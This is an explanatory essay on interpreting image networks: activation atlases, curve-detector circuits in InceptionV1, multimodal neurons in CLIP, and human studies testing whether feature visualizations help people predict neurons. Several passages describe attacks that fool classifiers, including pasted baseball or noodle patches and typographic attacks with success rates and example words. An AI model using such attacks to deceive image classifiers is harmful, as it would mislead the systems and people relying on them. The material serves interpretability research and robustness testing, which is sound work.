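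In the comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like a baseball. The vectors behind it supported several kinds of ball, most strongly "baseball". The researchers guessed that the network used the same detector for the red stitching on a ball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should push the network's answer toward "great white shark". They pasted a small photograph of a baseball into a picture of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer became "baseball".

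Comparing "snorkel" with "scuba diver" revealed a similar overlap. The scuba side included something round and metallic that strongly supported "steam locomotive", apparently because the network recognized air tanks with features it also used for locomotives. When "frying pan" was compared with "wok", the wok side contained noodles. The researchers suspected that the training photographs had shown noodles in woks more often than in frying pans.

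Carter and colleagues tested ten patches of each kind on 1,000 training images from the original class. The patches changed the network's classification to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images, and in about half when the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image. They compared each patch with one of random noise to check that it did more than cover part of the original object. OpenAI reported that adding noodles changed the classification from frying pan to wok 45% of the time, while some other attacks succeeded up to 93% of the time.

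These experiments are probably the strongest evidence in the atlas work, because the researchers used the pictures to make a surprising prediction and then confirmed it. Few people would have guessed that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale could make the network classify it as a shark. The noodle result is less impressive, because someone who had never seen an atlas might have thought of it.

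However, nobody reported how many promising pictures failed. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that some class comparisons yielded no usable patches, that some pictures had no effect when tried, and that they had tested only one network. The test photographs also came from the training set used to build the atlas, so the success rates may differ for new images. The researchers also noted that adversarial patches, which an optimizer designs to fool a network, work much more reliably. Someone who wanted to fool the network would therefore not need an atlas, but the atlas has the advantage of explaining why the attack works.

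### What an atlas leaves out

An atlas can only contain patterns that occurred in the sampled images. Carter and colleagues sampled from the training set to learn what the network had learned to recognize, and found that 100,000 vectors were often enough. But a network may respond unexpectedly to kinds of images missing from the sample, and the atlas would not show this. A few hundred neurons can also combine to produce an enormous number of patterns, and the atlas shows the common ones but not which new combinations are possible.

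Averaging can also create a vector that no image produced. Suppose a cell contains two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each from a different kind of image. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which matches neither. Feature inversion will still draw a picture for it, and a reader may take that picture for a concept the network uses. The choice of grid affects how often this happens, and Carter and colleagues warned that a poor choice can hide important features in the averages. The layout also depends on UMAP's settings, and another common algorithm, t-SNE, may arrange the same vectors differently. On the mixed4c atlas, the researchers could trace paths along which a single fruit became many or one person became a crowd. They noted that these paths were smooth on the map but might not be in the original 512 dimensions.

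As a remedy, the team tried grouping the vectors with several clustering algorithms before flattening them, but judged the resulting pictures worse and harder to interpret. They kept the two-dimensional grid, partly because it looked better and partly because it let readers zoom in and out.

Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) made the same objection from outside the team in *TopoAct*. They warned that averaging within a flattened map may introduce errors, because flattening distorts which vectors are neighbours. They instead sorted the vectors by length into overlapping ranges, clustered each range in the original space, and connected clusters that shared vectors. The resulting graph can show branches and loops that a flat map may hide. In InceptionV1 and a small ResNet, they found branches that corresponded to meaningful differences between classes. This suggests that at least some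 of the groups on the atlases are real, although the graph also depends on several adjustable settings.

Atlases are hard to compare, which is their most serious limitation for the question of whether interpretability kept up. Similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of two neighbouring layers. According to Carter and colleagues, comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks side by side reveals little. Someone who wanted to know how a larger network differed from InceptionV1 would have had to study a new atlas from scratch.

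### From features to circuits

An atlas shows which patterns occur in each layer but not how the network computes one from another. That information is in the weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed to read them, and summed up their approach in three claims they called speculative. First, features are the basic units of a neural network. They correspond to directions in activation space, which are often single neurons but can also be weighted combinations of neurons. Second, weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. Third, similar features and circuits form in different networks, a claim known as universality.

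Olah and colleagues compared the close study of individual neurons to early biology. The microscope revealed cells, which proved worth studying, though it did not produce a theory of the whole organism. In the same way, a researcher might learn more by explaining a few neurons completely than by summarizing the behaviour of an entire network. After thousands of hours studying neurons, Olah and colleagues believed that the typical neuron was understandable, although they knew of exceptions, such as one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

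Claims about circuits have the practical advantage of being easy to test. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. In one experiment, the OpenAI team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, and the network began to misclassify animals that faced right.

Reading the weights depends on feature visualization. A table of weights between neuron 110 and neuron 342 is meaningless until one knows what the two neurons respond to. *Visualizing Weights*, from the same series of articles, compares the pictures to the variable names that a programmer assigns when reverse-engineering a compiled program. InceptionV1 adds a complication, because its 1 by 1 filters reduce the number of grids before the 5 by 5 filters run. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together,

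$$W(c,i,j)=\sum_m w(m,i,j)\,r(m,c)$$

where $r(m,c)$ is the weight from earlier neuron $c$ to reduced grid $m$, and $w(m,i,j)$ is the weight of the large filter at position $(i,j)$ of that grid. The result gives the effect of each earlier neuron at each position. It is an approximation, since it ignores the rectifier between the two steps.

### How the weights build a curve

The team's most detailed example was a family of ten neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each most strongly at one orientation. They made a good test case because they lie between the edge detectors that everyone accepts and the detectors for ears or faces that many researchers doubt. They are also close enough to the input for someone to follow every connection back to the pixels.

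The network builds its curve detectors mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. A short piece of a curve is nearly straight, so a curve detector has positive weights for lines and small curves that match the direction of its arc at each point, and negative weights for curves that bend the opposite way.

A toy detector for an arch (∩) shows the principle. It has weights of +1 each for a rising line on the left, a horizontal line at the top and a falling line on the right, and −1 each for a falling line on the left and a rising line on the right. The constant is also −1.

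| Image | Left | Top | Right | Sum with constant | Output after rectification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch (∩) | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| Horizontal line at the top | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upside-down arch (∪) | −1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

The real weights have the same structure. The 5 by 5 weights between an early curve detector and a mixed3b curve detector of the same orientation form a curve of positive values, surrounded by zeros or small negative values. If the two detectors have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. Across the ten neurons, the pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the curve, so anyone who understands one circuit largely understands all ten. Olah and colleagues did not know what the many smaller weights to other neurons were for.

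Curve detectors in the third convolutional layer and in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. Those in mixed3b do not, and the negative weights may explain the difference.

### Testing the curve detectors

Pictures and weights might still mislead, so Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined the ten neurons in several other ways in *Curve Detectors*. Optimized images always contained curves, even when the researchers added a diversity term to encourage other solutions. They then studied neuron 379 in detail. It fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, a fixed number from each range of activation, without seeing the activations. The categories were curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation.

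Images that activated the neuron strongly were almost all curves. Among weak activations, which are far more common, many images seemed to have no curve at all. To decide how much these cases matter, the researchers weighted each activation level $a$ by how often it occurs:

$$\mathbb{E}[a]=\int a\,p(a)\,da$$

Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. The rest came from images that a person looking for curves had put in other categories. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this remainder to labelling errors and noise. To support this, they computed how much each mixed3a neuron had contributed to the activation and made pictures from the contributions. The pictures showed faint curves in many of the supposedly unrelated images.

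This defence is reasonable but somewhat circular. The contributions are exact, because the neuron's value before rectification is a weighted sum of mixed3a activations. But the pictures are made of the features those mixed3a neurons detect, and many of the most important features are lines and small curves, so a picture would probably look curved even if the photograph contained only a suggestion of a curve.

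The researchers also ran tests that did not depend on anyone's labels. When they rotated images that strongly activated one of the ten neurons, that neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next orientation took over. They also drew artificial curves of many radii and orientations. The best ones raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the neurons detect clocks or wheels that happen to contain curves.

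Barely visible changes in the orientation or curvature of the artificial curves could shift the neuron's activation by several standard deviations. "Detects curves" therefore describes the neuron's general behaviour well but is a poor guide to its exact response to a given image.

*Zoom In* had listed two further kinds of evidence. The first is that later neurons use the curve detectors as one would expect, to build circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. The second is that people who understand the circuit can rebuild it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set all of a small network's parameters, about 50,000, by hand, following the line-to-curve scheme. Its neurons responded to artificial curves approximately as InceptionV1's do across a range of radii and orientations, but were less robust to colour and texture. This proves that the proposed algorithm is enough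 to detect curves, but leaves open what the many small weights in InceptionV1 add. No earlier use of feature visualization had produced an explanation complete enough to rebuild a circuit from, though this one covered ten neurons and took months instead of the planned week.

Later research has supported the finding and revised its description. The ten neurons leave gaps between some orientations, which Cammarata and colleagues partly explained by other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary included additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the family. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, looked for groups of directions instead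 of single ones. They found one continuous family of activation patterns that all the curve neurons read from. On this account, the ten neurons are ten sample points on a continuous scale. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar line-to-curve circuit in vision transformers.

### A catalogue of early vision

The OpenAI group also examined all 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers and sorted most of them into families, based on optimized images, dataset examples and the weights to neighbouring layers. The newsletter Dynamically Typed summarized the result as a progression from raw pixels to object boundaries, basic shapes, eyes and crude detectors for very small heads.

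| Layer | Neurons | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 64 | edges at one exact position, contrasts between colours |
| Second convolution | 64 | edges regardless of exact position or which side is dark |
| Third convolution | 192 | lines, tiny curves, corners, simple textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | larger curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | 480 | object boundaries, spirals, parted fur, first heads |

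Many of these neurons have short explanations in terms of the previous layer. A second-layer edge detector combines a first-layer filter with its negative, so it responds whether the left or the right side is darker. In a detector for black-and-white images, almost all the large weights are negative and connect it to colour detectors, so it fires when none of those do.

High-low frequency detectors are a family of features that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that they come in all orientations, like the curve detectors, and that most weights into one of them either excite on the left and inhibit on the right or do the reverse. They probably help find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background, and boundary detectors in mixed3b use them for this. The researchers had not expected such a feature, so it is better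 evidence than the curve detectors that the method can discover things people are not already looking for.

The catalogue was also more specific than automatic labelling in places. An existing program had matched one mixed3b neuron most closely with cats, while the researchers concluded that it detected whiskers pointing left. But the evidence behind the entries is uneven. The researchers studied the curve detectors for months but many other neurons for only a few minutes. They thought some families were real and others were only convenient categories. Neurons were hardest to describe in mixed3b, where a number of them seemed to be a step toward detecting animal parts but still responded to many other things, so no short description fitted them.

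## The case that the methods kept up: multimodal neurons in CLIP

The InceptionV1 neurons that researchers could interpret each responded to things that look alike, such as edges, fur or the left side of a cat's whiskers. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) applied the same tools to CLIP and found neurons for a superhero, for East Africa and for mental illness. The Spider-Man neuron, number 244 in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, fires for photographs of people in the costume, comic-book drawings, spiders and an image of the word "spider". The closest equivalent in InceptionV1 was a neuron that responded to photographed faces, but not noticeably to drawings of faces or to text.

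The researchers called such neurons multimodal, after a 2005 study of human patients with electrodes in their brains. One patient had a neuron that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. For optimists about interpretability, the finding mattered because CLIP was the harder test. It had learned from captions instead of 1,000 predefined categories, so its neurons might well have been hard to interpret.

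### Why captions lead to such neurons

In training, CLIP has to match each image with its own caption out of a batch of 32,768 (Kahn, 2021, *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*). Since 32,768 is $2^{15}$, finding the right caption takes fifteen yes-or-no distinctions that each halve the remaining captions. Recognizing a man at a microphone supplies some of these distinctions, but many captions may still fit. Recognizing which politician he is narrows the choice much further. Goh and colleagues make the same point about sports photographs, which nobody can caption without knowing the sport and perhaps the players.

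Emotions matter for a similar reason, because a slight change of expression can change what a picture is about. The reason geography matters is less obvious. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Chris Olah, who helped lead the research, argued that the region neurons reflect how a photograph's location changes what people write about it, and do not stand for words like "Canada". A Canadian scene, for example, makes maple syrup a likelier topic. Many images on the internet also contain writing, on signs, logos or memes, that often bears on the caption, so a network that can read it has an advantage.

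Training also pushes the image encoder toward the abstract topics that text networks usually learn. If the text encoder represents "Christmas" and the image encoder has no corresponding feature, their vectors will match poorly, so either the text encoder has to drop the topic or the image encoder has to learn a visual version. Goh and colleagues also looked at an earlier experimental model that learned to predict the words of captions instead of matching whole captions to images. Its features seemed much the same, which suggests that the captions matter more than the matching procedure.

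### Fifty neurons from the last layer

OpenAI's statement that most of RN50x4's neurons are readily interpretable refers to the 2,560 neurons in the last convolutional layer and is based on a sample of 50. Goh and colleagues judged 38 of the 50 (76%) interpretable. Another nine were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several seemingly unrelated things, but the researchers could name each one. They could not make sense of the remaining three.

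They made this kind of judgement by looking at optimized images, the dataset examples that activated a neuron most, and the English words that activated it most when drawn as images. They gave a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%, which accounts for sampling error but not for errors of judgement. The people who classified the neurons had also developed the tools, and nobody tested whether an outsider could predict a neuron's response from its label. Zimmermann and colleagues later ran such tests on randomly chosen neurons from CLIP-trained networks.

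The count also depends on where one draws the line between a broad concept and a jumble. One neuron responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon", and the researchers considered it a colour neuron. Another responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and they considered it polysemantic. Both decisions seem right. But the "mental illness" neuron responds to words such as "depression" and "therapy", to insults such as "psycho", and more weakly to drugs and sad faces. It counts as one concept only because people associate these things. Someone who required a single visible pattern, as the curve detectors have, would accept far fewer of CLIP's neurons. Goh told Axios, in *Seeing like an AI* (2021), that a majority of the neurons are multimodal. The sample of 50 does not measure that separate claim, since a neuron can be interpretable and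 purely visual.

Across four CLIP models, Goh and colleagues sorted a selection of last-layer neurons into families, including regions, religions, brands, holidays, art styles, counting and periods of time. In RN50x4, they found 64 neurons for which the five most activating words were all geographic names. After allowing for less explicit words, such as "hockey" for Canada, they estimated that about 4% of the layer's neurons were region neurons, though a looser definition might raise that to 8%. Many of these neurons fire for the right part of an unlabelled world map. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he would never have guessed that so much of the layer was about geography. The region neurons were a surprise, as InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors had been.

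### Steering the picture towards a theme

A neuron that responds to a face, a logo and a word is a problem for activation maximization, because one image has to show all three. The optimizer tends to mix them into nonsense or draw only one. The diversity term from 2017 was one remedy, but it left the choice of variants to chance. Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualization, which lets the researcher choose a theme, such as faces, text, logos or architecture.

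The researcher first collects images that belong to the theme and trains a simple linear classifier to distinguish them from ordinary photographs. The classifier's inputs are the activations of one of the network's earlier layers. It learns one weight $w_i$ for each activation in that layer, positive if the activation is typical of the theme. Let $g_i(x)$ be these earlier activations for an image $x$, and let $f$ be the rest of the computation up to the neuron under study. The optimizer then maximizes

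$$f(g(x))+\sum_i w_i\,g_i(x)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial g_i}$$

The first part is the neuron's activation, as before. The second rewards earlier-layer activations that are typical of the theme and also raise the neuron's activation. A simpler extra term, $\sum_i w_i\,g_i(x)$, would reward everything typical of the theme, but the researchers found that it gave much worse pictures.

A toy example shows why. Suppose a neuron responds to a person's face and name, and the chosen theme is text. Images of text often contain ruled lines as well as letters, but ruled lines have no effect on this neuron. The last three columns give the reward for one more unit of each earlier activation, assuming its effect on the neuron is constant.

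| Earlier neuron detects | Effect on the neuron | Theme weight | Activation only | With the simpler term | Faceted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strokes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Eyes | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ruled lines | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary optimization produces mostly eyes. With the simpler term, the images are mostly letters but also include ruled lines and some eyes. Only the faceted version produces just letters.

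The researcher chooses the theme, so a face in a face-themed picture is no evidence that the neuron prefers faces. The expression is more informative. For the emotion neurons, the face-themed pictures show smiles, crying or wide-eyed shock to match the emotion. In their overview of the neuron families, Goh and colleagues printed whichever picture, ordinary or faceted, best illustrated each neuron, and they labeled each neuron after seeing hundreds of images that activated it. Many of the pictures therefore illustrate conclusions the researchers had reached partly by other means. They say they discovered the Spider-Man neuron through the dataset examples.

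The optimized image for a southern African region neuron clearly did more than illustrate what the researchers already knew. It contained the word "Imbewu", which meant nothing to them until they learned that it was the title of a South African television drama, so the word cannot have come from their own expectations.

They also searched for the text that best fits a neuron. CLIP scores the match between an image and a caption, and if one ignores where things are in the image, the score is roughly

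$$\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

Here $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the last convolutional layer, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the caption's vector and $W$ is a table of weights connecting the two. The researchers set $x_{\text{img}}$ to a single neuron and changed the caption step by step to raise the score. The resulting captions are garbled but recognizable. An incarceration neuron yielded phrases about inmates and corrections, and a happiness neuron yielded ones about smiles. The printed examples are the best from a set of 28.

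### The Trump neuron at every level of activation

A neuron's strongest responses are rare and may be unrepresentative. For a few neurons, the team therefore repeated the blind labelling from the curve detector study, this time including negative values. They ran millions of images through the network to find enough extreme examples, and Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images in all.

Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. For one of these neurons, they labelled about 650 images and measured activation in standard deviations from zero, before rectification. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images had to do with Trump. The images that activated the neuron strongly included photographs, caricatures, effigies and "Make America Great Again" hats. It fired more weakly for close associates such as Mike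 Pence and Steve Bannon.

To compare people in roughly the same type of scene, the researchers searched the web for pictures of eleven public figures giving a speech at a microphone and kept those that showed the face clearly. The neuron's typical response still varied with the person, and broadly matched an informal sense of how closely each was associated with Trump. They compare the neuron to a landscape of associations in which Trump is the highest peak.

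At the other end of the scale, images related to Black and gay rights seemed to produce strongly negative values. Only four images in the labelled set belonged to this category, so the team collected ten more for each of the two search terms without looking at their activations. Most fell between −3 and −6 standard deviations, and rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. were consistently at −4 or below. These values are evidence of which content the weights associate negatively with Trump, but rectification turns them all into zero, so the difference between −3 and −6 has no effect on the rest of the network.

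A profile of this kind shows how reliably a strong response indicates Trump, but not how many pictures of Trump barely activate the neuron, because those pictures would be lost among the huge number of unrelated images near zero. The researchers also did not calculate what share of the neuron's average output Trump accounts for, although they had done so for curves.

The profile of an East Africa neuron shows why medium activations matter. Across more than 400 images, the neuron responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium responses, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. A researcher who looked only at the top dataset examples would have called it a neuron for countries and missed what it usually responds to.

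### From neurons to classes

Knowing what a neuron responds to leaves open how the model uses it. Goh and colleagues studied this with a sparse linear readout, a classifier that computes a score for each ImageNet class $c$ as a weighted sum of last-layer activations $a_k$,

$$z_c=\sum_k v_{ck}\,a_k$$

with nearly all the weights $v_{ck}$ equal to zero. On average, each class used only three neurons. That is about 3,000 weights out of a possible 2.56 million, few enough for a person to read them all.

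The right class was among this classifier's top five guesses for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Its weights link neurons to related classes. Bird neurons support "bald eagle", "magpie" and "albatross", a neuron for string instruments supports "violin" and "banjo", and an underwater neuron supports a cluster of aquatic classes. These groupings resemble the hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its categories, although CLIP wasn't trained on the hierarchy or the labels.

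But 56.4% is low. The linear classifier in the team's later experiment ranked the right class first for 74.2% of images, which is a much harder standard. A few readable neurons per class therefore account for a good part of CLIP's ability to classify images, but the rest depends on many other weights that nobody has explained.

Combinations of neurons also help CLIP represent emotions that have no neuron of their own. Using the table $W$, the researchers identified the image neurons that best support captions such as "I feel jealous". Jealousy came out as success plus grumpiness, boredom as relaxation plus grumpiness, and surprise as celebration plus shock. Because the calculation is approximate, they checked it by raising the activation of the top neuron for each emotion while CLIP processed a blank image, and the score for the corresponding word rose. However, they had edited the equations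 by hand to remove neurons that respond to fragments of spelling.

### Written words that override the object

If one neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, then writing dollar signs across a picture of a dog should make the model more likely to classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI reported that it did, and that handwritten labels in photographs often fooled the model too. OpenAI called these typographic attacks.

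To measure how often the attack works, they printed a word eight times, in the same places, on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images. An attack succeeded if the target became the top class, excluding images that CLIP had already assigned to the target. In one example, the word "pizza" reduced the probability of "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5% and raised "pizza" to 83.7%.

| Printed text | Target class | Source of the idea | Pixels changed | Success rate |
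|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | a neuron | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | search through class names | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | a neuron | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | a neuron | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The most effective attacks succeeded 97% of the time. Hiding part of the object cannot explain these success rates, since a meaningless patch might confuse the classifier but would be unlikely to make it label nearly every image a waste container. For comparison, the patches that Carter and colleagues derived from activation atlases changed InceptionV1's answer as intended in about two out of five images.

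It is less clear how much studying the neurons helped in finding the attacks. According to Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks once the team knew that it used text to classify images. Anyone who knew that could have tried "pizza" without looking at the neurons, and the team found several attacks, including "shark" and "iPod", by trying short class names. The dollar signs are better evidence that the neurons helped, because a neuron for money links them to piggy banks. The experiment confirmed that link, though with the lowest success rate in the table.

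Olah considered the attacks valuable mainly as a check. He told 80,000 Hours that interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves, and that a concrete prediction about a system's behaviour gives them more reason to trust their account. He suspected the weakness might be easy to fix. *SCAM* (2025) found that typographic attacks still lowered the accuracy of newer models, while *Dyslexify* (2025) made CLIP more resistant by switching off a few attention heads in its image encoder.

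### Biased associations

The same inspection revealed neurons with associations that OpenAI considered harmful, including a "Middle East" neuron linked to terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The last of these recalls an earlier scandal over automatic photo tagging.

A single neuron might give a false impression, so Goh and colleagues also compared whole activation vectors. They showed CLIP images of individual words and subtracted the average vector for 10,000 English words to remove what all images of text have in common. Among words that do not contain "terror", "Muslims" had the vector closest to that of "Terrorist", with a cosine similarity of 0.52. Similarly, in the emotion equations, a neuron for overweight people contributed to "confident", and one for Asian culture contributed to "pressured".

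These results are a warning about how CLIP might behave, but the researchers did not measure whether it treats anyone unfairly in use. A neuron for a sensitive subject can also be helpful. One "toxic" neuron responds to hate speech and sexual content, and might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that condemns it. The search was useful partly because it was so broad. Olah told 80,000 Hours that CLIP has a neuron for almost every trait that US discrimination law protects, including pregnancy, and another for parenthood, which few people testing a vision model for bias would think of.

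Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested to Kahn that a fairly small number of additional training examples could correct such associations. The same year, Olah said he knew of no compelling case in which this kind of interpretability research had improved a model. By that measure, the researchers who interpreted CLIP had achieved less than Zeiler and Fergus, who used their pictures to build a better version of AlexNet.

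### San Francisco and the larger models

OpenAI's researchers noticed that the San Francisco neuron was missing when they ran their personal photographs through CLIP, which often recognized the city and sometimes even the neighbourhood. The ability also did not break down into a few simpler parts, such as a neuron for California and another for cities. OpenAI concluded that the information must be in the activations "in a more exotic way", perhaps as a direction that involves many neurons.

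Some arithmetic shows how a direction can escape a search through neurons. Suppose that a San Francisco photograph shifts each of the 2,560 neurons by a tenth of its usual standard deviation, some up and some down. Nobody studying one neuron at a time would notice. But a weighted sum can count every shift as positive, and if the neurons vary independently, the sum moves by

$$\frac{0.1\times 2560}{\sqrt{2560}}\approx 5$$

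standard deviations, which is easy to detect. Real neurons do not vary independently, and nobody has shown that CLIP represents San Francisco like this. In the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) did find such a direction for San Francisco, using sparse autoencoders.

San Francisco is probably not a rare exception. Goh and colleagues note that CLIP uses combinations of neurons to represent the vast majority of people it can recognize, rather than a separate neuron for each person. The Trump neuron, for instance, helps represent Mike Pence. A list of neurons with clear names therefore overstates how much of CLIP's knowledge a person could learn by examining neurons one at a time.

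The study also went less deep than the work on InceptionV1, in which the OpenAI group followed the weights from the pixels to the curve detectors and rebuilt the circuit by hand. For CLIP, they followed the weights forward from the last layer to classes and captions, but did not trace how earlier layers combine a red-and-blue costume, a drawing and a printed word into one Spider-Man neuron. So there is good evidence that the method kept up in making one layer readable and in supporting predictions such as the one about dollar signs, but much less evidence that it kept up in explaining how the network computes what it does.

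RN50x4 was not the largest CLIP model either. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* also describes convolutional versions with 3,072 and 4,096 neurons in the last layer, as well as vision transformers. Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in all the sizes they examined, but they concentrated on a middle-sized model. They had trouble getting feature visualization to produce usable images for the largest models and did not know why. Two years later, *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) described the same difficulty with deeper networks in general. Its remedy holds the strength of each frequency in the image constant and lets the optimizer change only the phases, which determine where the waves line up to form edges and shapes.

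## The case that the pictures explain less than they seem to

OpenAI's researchers judged 38 of 50 CLIP neurons interpretable without testing whether the pictures helped anyone predict what a neuron would do. Critics see the lack of such tests as the central weakness of feature visualization research. They consider a convincing picture only a hypothesis about a neuron. A picture of a dog's snout suggests that the neuron detects snouts, but it may respond to any dark round spot, or to other things that happened not to appear in the optimized image.

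Such warnings are fairly old, and *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) collects several. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that the clear examples in publications might be exceptions. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos warned in 2020 that the pictures lead people to assume that a picture represents the neuron's behaviour and that the neuron represents the network's. Activation maximization dates from 2009, but until 2020 no one had measured how well its images help people predict activations inside a network.

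### One trial of the forced-choice test

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced the forced-choice test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* and applied it to InceptionV1. One trial, for a neuron in mixed4a, showed two groups of nine optimized images. One group was optimized to maximize the neuron's average activation, and the other to minimize it. The test uses activations before rectification, so they can be negative. Between the groups were two photographs from ImageNet's validation set. One showed a frog and activated the neuron strongly, and the other was among the 20 that activated it least.

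The participant had to decide which photograph strongly activated the neuron. They answered by clicking a number from 1 to 3 next to that photograph to show how confident they were, with no time limit. A green frame then marked the right answer.

The strongly activating images in this trial contained eyes and earthy colours, while the others contained eyes and shapes like limbs. A frog has all of these, so the trial was harder than it sounds. The participant had to work out that the colours mattered more than the limbs. Eight of ten participants answered correctly for this neuron when they saw optimized images, and nine did when they saw dataset examples. Each participant saw different photographs.

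### What people could predict

The ten participants in the first experiment all knew about convolutional networks. They answered questions about 45 neurons from all nine InceptionV1 modules. Borowski and colleagues drew 36 of these neurons at random and picked the other nine for their clear pictures. A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without special knowledge, and covered 80 neurons. It also tested the effect of showing people only one strongly activating image instead of nine of each kind.

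| Explanation shown | First experiment, 9 + 9 images | Second experiment, 9 + 9 images | Second experiment, 1 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | not tested | not tested |
| Optimized images | 82% | 72% | 64% |
| Dataset examples | 92% | 91% | 73% |

Optimized images clearly helped. If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognize the answer, their accuracy is $p=k+(1-k)/2$, where $k$ is the share of trials in which they recognized it. Their 82% accuracy with optimized images then means that they recognized the answer in 64% of trials, compared with 84% for dataset examples. Participants were also more confident with dataset examples, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. This surprised the researchers, who had included the dataset examples as a simple baseline. Zimmermann and colleagues found the same ranking in their later comparison of nine models.

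The neurons picked for their clear pictures were at most slightly easier for participants than the random ones, so the published examples may be fairly representative in this respect, contrary to what the critics suspected. Experts did no better than lay participants.

The 82% accuracy is probably close to the best that people can do with the pictures, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the neuron's range, and most pairs differ much less. Borowski and colleagues also admitted that they were often surprised when participants found the right answer, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

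Participants who saw photographs also had to judge photographs, so defenders of optimized images can object that the comparison was unfair. Borowski and colleagues replied that interpretability is mainly meant to explain how networks respond to natural images. They also found that the optimized images activated the neurons about ten times as strongly as the top photographs did. When they stopped the optimizer at the photographs' activation level, the images were pale and showed hardly any meaningful features, so the recognizable part of the picture appears only at activations that real images don't reach.

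A stronger objection is that the forced-choice test cannot measure whether people have learned to separate what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. *Feature Visualization* had argued that optimization makes this distinction. Its examples include a mixed4a neuron that seemed to detect baseballs in dataset examples but stripes in optimized images. Someone who has seen nine baseballs will pick the photograph of a baseball and be right, even if the neuron detects only the stitching.

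### Covering part of a photograph

Comments from Chris Olah and others on the first study prompted a follow-up, according to its project page. In that follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reasoned that anyone who knows what causes a neuron to fire should be able to predict how it responds when part of the image is hidden.

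They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part of it. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the neuron more. The study covered 18 of the neurons from the first experiment, with 50 online participants in each of five groups. The groups saw different reference images, all of which strongly activated the neuron.

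| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimized images | 67% |
| Nine dataset examples, the same blurred except for the most important patch, or five dataset examples with four optimized images | 66% to 67% |

People were right 60% of the time without any explanation because the important part of a photograph is often obvious. A rule that always chose the copy with the plainer region covered was right 63% of the time. Optimized images raised accuracy by seven percentage points over the group without references, and the alternatives raised it by the same amount, within a point. The study therefore found no sign that optimized images reveal causes better than the alternatives do.

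That is weaker than showing they have no such advantage. The margins of error were three to five points, and even the two researchers who designed the task scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. The gap between the worst and best results was so small that a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

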